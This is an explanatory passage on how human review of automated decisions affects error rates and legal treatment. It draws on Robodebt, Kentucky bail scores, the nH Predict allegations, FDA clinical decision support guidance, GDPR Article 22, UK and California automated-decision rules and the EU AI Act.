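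Robodebt's designers also made the facts harder to supply. DHS asked people about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed. Some people had moved house and never received the letter, but the software averaged their income as if they had received it and not replied. About 60% of people did not respond in the 2015 pilot, so DHS had good reason to expect that most people would not reply. It still launched a system in which not replying led to a debt.

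Deferral, in which the system hands an uncertain case to a person, helps only if the case looks unusual in the data. The student's record looks ordinary, with one annual income and one employer. A free-text box would let the student supply the missing fact, provided that somebody reads it before the decision takes effect. Otherwise, the people most at risk are those whose circumstances differ from what the designers expected, such as strong pupils at historically weak schools when England calculated grades by formula in 2020.

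### The record of staff disagreement

An officer who overrides a wrong output corrects one decision and leaves a record. If officers in several towns keep changing the same kind of output, their records point to a fault that none of them could have identified alone. Once outputs take effect automatically, there are no overrides, and the organisation has to learn about faults from audits, complaints and appeals. Complaints and appeals are a biased sample of errors because they come mostly from people who lost out and had the time and confidence to object. People whom the software overpaid have little reason to report it.

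In 2014, before launching Robodebt, DHS staff compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones and found that just over 95% of the amounts differed. Some differences may have been small, but if most were real errors, even reviewers who caught very few of them would have done more good than harm. DHS still took people out of the calculation. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that in the online phase there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". Without routine manual calculations, DHS also lost its usual way of noticing errors in the averaged debts.

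It pointed instead to the roughly 80% of people sent letters between July and December 2016 who ended up with a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, which DHS denied. Neither percentage measured errors, because the 80% counted every debt that averaging had wrongly created, including those that nobody challenged.

Some staff and tribunal members still objected. Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, raised concerns with supervisors in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. According to The Qldr's *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*, another former employee told the Commission that managers answered each concern by saying "the system was working as intended". Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS corrected the individual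 cases but continued the practice, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level.

The information was therefore lost partly because of automation and partly by the choice of managers who did not want it. An organisation can replace override records by regularly recalculating a random sample of cases by hand, but a record of errors protects people only if someone with the authority to stop the system has to respond to it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended better channels for staff feedback and a system for bringing significant tribunal cases to senior officials. It described Robodebt as a "massive systemic failure" on which individual rights of review "could make no impression".

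### Responsibility spread across many people

When a visa officer wrongly refuses an application, the officer's name is on the file and someone has to explain the decision. This can be unfair to the officer, as Green's example of the Detroit police shows. A fully automated decision has no equivalent person. Caetano and colleagues describe front-line staff being replaced by developers, who may not know the business well, and managers, who may not understand the technology well enough to instruct the developers. Each group can truthfully say that another group decided an essential part of the outcome.

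At least three public bodies had a part in Robodebt. DHS ran it, the tax office supplied the data, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the underlying law. That department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the legislation. The 2015 proposal to ministers did not mention averaging and said that the way of assessing income would not change. The government later argued that the tax office did not have to be certain how DHS used the data, but the Commission doubted this. AAP's *Kathryn Campbell* reports that an inquiry into public servants' conduct found some senior officials had deflected accountability after giving junior staff unsustainable workloads.

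The Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), whose investigators reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for ministers, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The NACC did not refer either person to prosecutors because the admissible evidence was insufficient. Both findings concern what officials told other officials, and neither makes anyone answerable for a particular wrong debt. They came nearly ten years after the online launch.

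Automation can also make responsibility easier to trace because a written rule, unlike an officer's hunch, has authors, versions and approval dates. The Commission could work out from drafts and emails how the word "averaging" had disappeared from the proposal, but only through an inquiry that received more than 958,000 documents. An organisation that wants an answer sooner has to decide before launch who can stop the system and who is responsible for each kind of fault.

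### Three kinds of mandatory use

Some of these hazards also arise when people remain involved but can no longer choose whether to use a system. The table below shows how each kind of mandatory use affects the risk.

| What is mandatory | Catch rate | People exposed | Comparison with untreated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff must consult the output | Can rise or fall, because staff remain free to disagree | Also those whose officer would have ignored the output | Possible only if some cases go without the output |
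| Staff must follow the output | Close to zero, unless staff can make exceptions | Everyone whose case receives an output | Largely lost, because staff never try the alternative |
| People affected cannot refuse it | Unchanged for staff, but people can no longer avoid an output they know is wrong | Also those who would have opted out | No opt-outs left to compare |

Requiring staff to consult the system mainly affects those who used to ignore its output, who can now be misled by a wrong score. Their catch rate may differ from that of colleagues who chose to use the system, and may possibly be higher. In the labelling experiment described earlier, people with a favourable view of AI corrected fewer wrong suggestions, and such people are likely to be the first to adopt a tool. A catch rate measured on volunteers therefore may not apply once use is mandatory.

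The best way to test whether a duty to consult a risk score improves decisions is to withhold the score in some cases at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe the first randomised field trial of a risk score given to judges, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a score used in American bail decisions, followed them 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly predicted reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score. A law requiring every judge to consult a score in every case would prevent such a trial.

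A duty to follow the output has a much larger effect. Officers who can recognise 40% of the software's errors but are not allowed to change the output have a catch rate of zero. Their false override rate is also zero, so the number of wrong decisions is the same as with no reviewer. The officers can still notice unforeseen facts and write down their objections. This gives the organisation information that a fully automated system would not, but only if the organisation asks for the objections and reads them.

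Robodebt came close to this arrangement in 2017, when the minister responsible had DHS add a manual step before the software calculated an averaged debt. The averaging rule stayed the same, and DHS still used it to calculate between about 52% and 66% of debts over the next three financial years. An assessor who checked only whether a person was involved would have recorded an improvement.

Errors are also harder to detect when a system's output is binding. Even in ordinary bail decisions, nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released, which researchers call the selective label problem. While judges are free to disagree, some release people whom others would have jailed, and researchers can compare the results. If the score is binding, as it is for parole in Louisiana, people whose scores disqualify them are never released early, so the state cannot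 learn which of them would have stayed out of trouble.

People who cannot refuse a system lose a safeguard that does not depend on staff. A patient who finds the kiosk confusing, or who knows that none of its questions fit, is often the first to realise that the score will be wrong. Removing the option to ask for a nurse exposes these patients to the system too. It also removes a comparison group, though a weak one, because people who opt out usually differ from those who don't. A right to refuse gives little protection if silence counts as acceptance. If Robodebt had offered this right, the roughly 60% of people in the pilot who never replied would not have used it.

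### Kentucky's pretrial scores

In 2011 Kentucky made a pretrial risk score a compulsory part of the bail decision. Judges had to consider how likely a defendant was to miss court or commit another offence, and release without a money bond became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could depart from this default by giving a reason, so the law required them to consult the score but only mildly encouraged them to follow it.

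In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. Bail practice changed considerably when a state law began requiring judges to consider risk assessments, as judges set fewer money bonds. The share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The changes eroded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for different trends across regions.

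A risk assessment based on the first months under the law would have overstated the score's influence a few years later. Judges deferred to the score less over time, although automation bias would lead one to expect more deference as they got used to it. The influence of a sentencing tool on judges in Virginia also declined over time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. They see no evidence of over-reliance in the research on judges so far, though it covers few tools and almost entirely American courts.

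These results do not show whether the judges were right to drift back. The law applied to the whole state at once, so Stevenson had to compare cases before and after it, with no unaffected Kentucky courts as a comparison group. The law also changed other parts of criminal justice. If the state had introduced the duty county by county in random order, it could have separated the effect of the score from that of other changes.

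### Targets and the nH Predict tool

An employer that requires staff to consult a system can come close to requiring them to follow it, without changing any written rule. This is the central accusation about nH Predict, software that forecasts how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The company behind it, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of the US public insurance for older people.

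In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the health news outlet STAT that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. They relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees. UnitedHealth denies that the tool, nH Predict, makes coverage decisions. The company describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

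If the reported target applied to each patient, case managers would have almost no room for judgement. One per cent of a 20-day forecast is less than five hours, so they could not allow even one extra day. If the target applied to the average across many patients, they could extend one stay but would have to shorten others. Either way, staff who corrected only the forecasts that were too short would miss the target, even if their corrections were accurate. The catch rate could fall sharply even though a person still formally made every decision.

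Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota the same month. They allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgement and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Even if accurate, that figure would not be the tool's error rate, because patients with the strongest cases are the most likely to appeal, and the families also allege that only a tiny fraction of patients do so.

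In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaced them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith went forward. They rest on the company's plan documents, which told members that clinical staff and physicians would decide on coverage. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling contains no finding on how staff used nH Predict or whether it caused a wrongful denial. The account of the targets still rests on press reporting, and the tool's central role is still an allegation. But the surviving claims raise the question of who decided in practice, which was left unanswered when the UK Home Office withdrew its streaming tool.

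### Arbitrary and biased departures

Supporters of binding rules reply that discretion lets staff act on prejudice, tiredness and irrelevant impressions, as well as on facts that the designers missed. Caetano and colleagues accept that human decisions are often biased and inconsistent, and that organisations which never measure these problems may not know how bad they are. Two people with identical cases may get different decisions because one officer is harsher than the other.

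The research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review supports part of this reply. In Virginia, judges departed from the sentencing tool's advice differently depending on the convicted person's race, and tended towards longer sentences for Black people. A ban on departures would have removed that source of unequal treatment, though not any bias in the score itself. Another study in the review estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct before trial.

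In a study of 62 judges, those who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people for having out-of-state addresses, a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. A rule requiring judges to follow the algorithm would have prevented the second group's mistakes, but it would also have stopped the first group from correcting the algorithm's.

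The evidence therefore favours making the system's output binding for some decisions rather than all of them. One analysis in the review found that an algorithm improved on judges when it replaced them only where they made systematic mistakes. When it replaced them in every decision, whether the result was better depended on how one weighed crime against detention. But an agency can find out where its staff make systematic mistakes only if it lets them disagree with the output, and records what happens, before making the output binding.

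## Rules that depend on whether a human decides

Whether staff can disagree with an output also affects which law applies. Several legal regimes regulate software lightly or not at all when it advises a person, but much more strictly when it decides alone. Legislators have a reason to distinguish the two, since a person who can stop a wrong output may reduce the risk. But they also have to define how much that person must do, and the definitions differ considerably between American medical device law, European data protection law and California's privacy rules.

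### The US exemption for clinical decision support

In the United States, software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is generally a medical device, and its maker may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Congress took some software for clinicians out of the device definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, the agency explains how it interprets the four criteria for this exemption. Developers must intend their software to meet all of them:

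1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
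4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria concern data. One glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Software that analyses the series is a device, even if a doctor carefully checks the output. The doctor's role matters only for the third and fourth criteria.

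Under the third criterion, software may inform or influence a clinician's judgement but may not replace or direct it. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets this criterion, but a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not. The agency's 2022 guidance counted a risk score for a particular disease as such an output. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of that guidance argued that the agency had imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and held back useful software.

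The rule against specific outputs would also penalise good advice if applied strictly. If only one antibiotic suits a patient, software that recommends only that antibiotic fails the third criterion, but it would pass if it added two poor alternatives. When the agency revised the guidance in January 2026, it stated that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single course of care. The exception does not cover software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury, because those patients may need immediate treatment.

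Despite this leniency, the software is still legally a device. The guidance binds neither the FDA nor the public, so later FDA leadership could start enforcing the requirements without asking Congress. The developer is also the first to judge whether a patient has only one appropriate option, and the agency does not have to check that judgement before the software goes on sale.

The fourth criterion is whether a clinician could check the recommendation. The agency advises developers to state who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, how they built and validated it, and what is missing or unusual in the individual patient's record. Two of the agency's examples differ mainly in how much they disclose. One program, which is exempt, ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, gives the doctor the full reports, and identifies the studies that best match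 the patient. Another ranks depression treatments in much the same way but is a device because it provides neither the full reports nor the matching studies.

That comparison does not consider accuracy. The agency also classes a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram as a device, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Clinicians cannot see which variables influenced the suggestion or judge whether patients at those sites resemble their own. The agency can therefore regulate an opaque program as a device even if it is usually right, and exempt a transparent one that is often wrong. This makes sense if clinicians use what developers disclose to catch errors, but the experiments on explanations suggest they don't always do so.

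The agency does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It also considers automation bias worse when people must act urgently, and it counts both following wrong advice and failing to act because no alert appeared as errors. The triage score from the hypothetical emergency department would therefore probably be a device even if a nurse made the decision. The score meets the first two criteria because age, complaint and a single reading of pulse and blood pressure are medical information, but a triage nurse has only minutes to decide.

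The 29 January version makes a small correction to the one issued on 6 January, removing references to urgency from the agency's account of the third criterion. Several of its examples still cite both the third and fourth criteria. The correction changes little in practice, because the leniency for single recommendations applies only to software that meets the other criteria, and urgent recommendations fail the fourth.

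All four criteria depend on what the developer intends. The agency notes that developers may sometimes need usability tests to check whether clinicians can review a recommendation, but the exemption does not depend on how many errors clinicians catch. It also does not clearly lapse if a hospital manager later tells staff to follow every recommendation, although that order would remove most of the protection that justified the exemption.

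### One cardiovascular score in three settings

One of the FDA's examples is software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. It might give a 60-year-old a 12% risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, which a doctor considers when deciding whether to prescribe a statin. The software uses medical information, so it meets the first two criteria. It produces a single output, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements as long as the developer discloses enough for the doctor to check the score.

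In the second setting, the software uses the same data to predict an event in the next 24 hours. A doctor still receives the score and decides what to do, but the agency regards this version as a device that it will continue to oversee. The agency gives no reason alongside the example, but its account of the fourth criterion contains one. A doctor who reads that a patient may have a heart attack tonight has little time to study how the developer validated the score. Similarly, process safety engineers credit an operator with reducing risk only if the operator has enough time to respond to the alarm.

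In the third setting, the software produces the ten-year score without a clinician. An app might show the score directly to patients, or a clinic's system might use it to issue statin prescriptions automatically. The app fails the third criterion because its user is not a health professional. The prescribing system fails because it replaces a professional's judgement, and nobody carries out the review that the fourth criterion assumes. Both are devices, though the FDA has separate, more lenient policies for some low-risk patient software. Devices can still be allowed, and the FDA has authorised some systems that work without a clinician's interpretation.

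The first and third settings can use the same code with the same accuracy. If the clinic removes the doctor, errors the doctor would have caught take effect, and the software also loses its favourable legal position. In this case, the legal change matches the change in risk quite well.

It does so less well where urgency is the deciding factor. The agency names no cut-off between 24 hours and the long term. It is lenient towards software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but treats as a device software that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care. Decisions that are not urgent can also do great harm. If the ten-year score were consistently too low for one group of patients, thousands of them could miss preventive treatment. Each doctor would have time to check the score, but might never see enough heart attacks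 to notice the pattern.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule applies in many fields, including lending, employment, health and education. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats it as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

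The word "solely" excludes decisions that a person makes with help from software. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities tried to stop organisations from exploiting this. They wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines did not settle what happens when one organisation calculates a score and another uses it to decide.

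The Court of Justice considered that question in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

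In December 2023 the Court rejected that argument. It held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the score.

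The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could not use the right to information about automated decisions against SCHUFA, and the lender would usually be unable to explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Treating the score as a decision places the duty to explain on the organisation that has the information. The German judges had serious doubts about the national provision in question, and the Court left them to decide whether it validly authorised the scoring.

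The judgment could matter well beyond credit. A university that bought applicant scores from an outside company and rejected nearly everyone below a cutoff would raise the same issue, even if an admissions officer signed each rejection. But the Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and its wording concerns contracts, so judges would have to decide how far the reasoning extends to public services.

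How often people depart from a score is useful evidence of such reliance, but not proof. As with the green visa applications at Croydon, a high rate of agreement could mean that staff drew strongly on the output or that they examined each case and reached the same conclusion.

### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with a list of the circumstances in which organisations may make them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

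The second change could matter more than the first. A bank employee can nearly always assess a loan application by hand, so on a strict reading automation is hardly ever necessary. The Commission's wording would let the bank rely on the contract exception anyway. Businesses welcomed the added certainty. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

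The existing Article 22 applies until both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopt a replacement. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations in February, and a second compromise text followed in April. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise had dropped the amendment to Article 22.

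### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person). The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

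The reform has changed the consequences of the test more than the test itself. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* notes that strict limits remain for "special category" data, which include information about health and ethnic origin. A hospital that automated its triage would therefore still face those limits, whereas a university that ranked applicants by their exam marks might not.

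The reform also weakens the incentive to add a token reviewer. Under a general ban, an organisation with no applicable exception must involve a person or give up the system, whereas the UK rules let it admit that the system decides and provide the safeguards instead. People then at least know whom to challenge, but they lose the stronger protection of the ban.

Police forces and other law enforcement bodies follow separate provisions in the Data Protection Act, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Since February 2026, these have used the same test of meaningful human involvement, but they cover only decisions with adverse effects. If software released one suspect and kept another in custody, only the detention would count as a significant decision. Wrongly releasing a dangerous suspect can harm other people, but the definition does not cover that harm.

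The statute does not specify what makes involvement meaningful. In March 2026 the regulator, the ICO, began consulting on draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, employers must ensure that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. This closely matches the definition of human review used here. Under this requirement, a later appeal cannot turn an automated decision into a human one. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

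### California's test of replacing human decisions

California's rules on automated decisions come from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law. They apply when a business uses technology to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making in a significant decision. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, under which a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses an output to decide "without human involvement". For involvement to count, the reviewer must:

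- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, which includes much ordinary decision support. The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the definition to focus on a higher-risk use and make the rules simpler for businesses, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The agency also dropped criminal justice and insurance from the list of significant decisions, leaving lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Courts and state schools fall outside the rules in any case, because the privacy law covers only certain businesses.

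A business that falls within the definition has to notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and usually let them opt out. One of the opt-out exceptions listed in CompliancePoint's *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized* covers businesses that let people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. As in the UK, the appeal is a safeguard, and the decision still counts as automated.

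A business that uses the technology for a significant decision must also carry out a risk assessment. If it has a qualifying reviewer, the decision no longer triggers this requirement, although other uses of personal data may. The agency deleted a draft provision under which the assessment would have covered the need for human involvement. A business can therefore avoid this assessment by assuming that its reviewer reduces the risk, even though testing that assumption would be one of the assessment's most useful functions.

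The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. But according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for automated decisions, so nobody yet knows how strictly the agency will apply its test.

| Regime | Human role that avoids the stricter rules | Otherwise | Position in December 2026 |
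|---|---|---|---|
| US device exemption | A clinician can independently review the basis of advice that does not direct the decision | Device regulation | In force, with guidance from January 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person makes the decision without drawing strongly on an automated score | Prohibition with three exceptions | In force, with amendments proposed in 2025 |
| UK data protection law | A person is meaningfully involved in taking the decision | Safeguards, with stricter limits for special category data | In force since 5 February 2026 |
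| California privacy rules | A reviewer understands and analyses the output and can change the decision | Notice, access and usually an opt-out | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |

### Nominal review

Critics of these tests argue that they reward organisations for adding a person who does very little. EPIC (2025), an American privacy organisation, told the California Privacy Protection Agency that its definition ignored people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. Other critics, whose comments appear in the agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, said that businesses had used minimal human involvement to get around New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They feared the same would happen in California, where a company could pay someone to approve hundreds of rankings a day and escape the rules.

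The agency replied that its definition sets a performance standard and that a business cannot exempt itself through self-certification alone. An employee who approves rankings without reading them does not analyse the output, so the company would still have to comply. The standard deals well with this crudest form of nominal review. Such tests now depend on what the person knew and could change, not just on whether a person was present.

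The definition covers reviewers' competence and authority but does not mention time. Some critics wanted the regulations to require that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency left the wording unchanged, reasoning that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. A company that set daily targets as high as those for green visa applications could still argue that its reviewers had analysed every output.

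Violations will also be hard to detect. A company that thinks its reviewers qualify doesn't send the notice, so a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved and has little reason to complain. Regulators would have to get evidence from inside the company, such as how long reviewers spend on each case, what material they open before deciding, and how often they change the software's result.

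Even a company that follows the rules carefully may not reduce errors. The officers in the hypothetical benefits office understand the software, examine every claim and can change any result, so they would satisfy the California test if it applied to them. But with the more accurate versions of the software, they introduced more errors than they corrected. None of the four regimes makes the lighter treatment depend on the catch rate or the false override rate. Legislators may have other reasons for wanting a person to decide, such as giving people someone who will listen, but those reasons do not justify treating the decision as less likely to be wrong.

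The tests can discourage better forms of review. Some businesses asked the California agency to consider whether reviewers were equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, instead of expecting them to review every output. The agency refused. This was reasonable, because a company could decide that review was almost never appropriate. But the benefits office made fewer errors when its officers reviewed only the claims that the software had flagged as doubtful. A case-by-case test would treat all its other decisions as fully automated and apply the stricter rules to them, so an office that wanted to avoid those rules would have to choose the arrangement that produced more errors.

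California has since taken a different approach to discipline and dismissal at work. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) gives the text of a law that the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and that applies from 1 July 2027. The law covers software that assists a decision as well as software that replaces one, and it applies to public employers such as school districts. Employers may not rely solely on such software to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer may not use output that the person cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate.

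An employer that adds a reviewer is therefore still covered by this law, which also specifies what the reviewer must establish. If someone shows in a lawsuit that the employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The reviewer may corroborate the output with personnel files, examples of the employee's work or witnesses, but may also use the same data that produced it, so the corroboration could still be weak. If a faulty door sensor recorded an employee as absent, a reviewer who checked only the attendance log would confirm the mistake.

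## Rules that classify systems by purpose or by score

A business can avoid California's rules on automated decisions by adding a qualified reviewer. Adding one would not change a system's classification under the EU's AI Act, which classifies systems by purpose. It would have very little effect under Canada's federal directive, because departments add up points for dozens of answers and only a few of them concern the reviewer. Organisations therefore gain little from nominal review under either approach, but removing a reviewer also hardly changes the classification.

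### Listed uses in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety check. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits, policing, migration and justice.

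The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make intended purpose the only test for Annex III. The Commission reasons that a person who checks the output does not change what the system is for, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Annex III includes emergency patient triage. If the hypothetical hospital's urgency score used machine learning, it would be high-risk whether a nurse may ignore it, a nurse needs a senior doctor's permission to depart from it, or a kiosk applies it with no nurse. In the earlier example, those three arrangements left very different numbers of patients too low in the queue.

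One practical reason for this is that providers have to classify a system before they sell it, when they cannot know how each hospital will staff its triage desk. A class that depended on staffing could differ between two hospitals with identical software. The drawback is that careful review does not lower a system's class. Car engineers assign a fault a lower safety level if drivers can easily control it, but a system whose provider has good evidence that nurses catch 90% of its errors stays in the same class as one whose customers employ no nurses.

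Providers cannot define the intended purpose however they like. To determine it, the European Commission looks at the instructions, sales material and technical documentation together, including the conditions of use they describe. If a provider markets a general-purpose chatbot for almost any task and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not help a provider whose sales examples promote them.

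The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as those that infer from their input how to produce an output. Robodebt applied fixed rules written by officials, so a similar scheme in an EU country would probably fall outside the Act, even if it harmed many people.

The Commission published the guidelines as a draft for comment in May 2026. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (Paul, Weiss, 2026), a law firm's summary from late July, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper from September, both still describe them as a draft. Even a final version would not bind anyone, because only the Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

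The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet either, so nobody has experience of how the oversight duties work. EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Legislators delayed the duties partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies had published one by then, on quality management.

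### The four exemptions in Article 6(3)

Even when a system's use is on the list, the provider can exempt the system from the high-risk class if it performs one of four kinds of task. The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

| Exempt task | Example | What would end the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Filing scanned visa documents in fixed folders | Ranking the documents or labelling some "less useful" |
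| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Producing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Replacing or influencing a decision without proper human review |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the individual case |

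A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions, and the provider judges whether it does, subject to supervision by national authorities. There is no further assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk, so the European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly.

The exemption for detecting patterns reverses the usual arrangement by having software check people's work. For example, the software could flag a benefits officer's refusal that differs from past refusals in similar cases. Someone must then review the evidence behind the refusal and judge whether the difference matters. An office that let the software reverse unusual decisions by itself would lose the exemption. Of the four exemptions, only this one explicitly makes human review a condition.

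Human involvement can still help a provider show what kind of task a system performs. For example, software that finds legal provisions for an officer is preparatory partly because the officer then carries out the whole assessment. But the Commission does not allow a provider to classify a system as low-risk just because its instructions call for a human reviewer.

It is also meant to stop providers from splitting a system into parts that look harmless. If one module extracts facts from an application, another compares them with past cases and a third orders the queue, the provider has to classify the combination. Each module might qualify for an exemption on its own, but none does if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals.

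### Material influence and profiling

The four exemptions exist because systems doing such tasks do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. According to the Act's preamble, this means that they do not affect the substance of the decision, and thereby its outcome, whether a person or a machine decides.

The Commission applies this strictly to decision support. General background information can count as preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case plays "a decisive role" and cannot. The presumption that such advice is decisive oversimplifies how people behave. Kentucky's judges came to rely less on their risk score, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often ignored their AI. But a biased AI still shifted the overall pattern of choices in that experiment, so the presumption is reasonable for deciding which systems need safeguards.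 It would be a poor basis for estimating how many errors a reviewer lets through.

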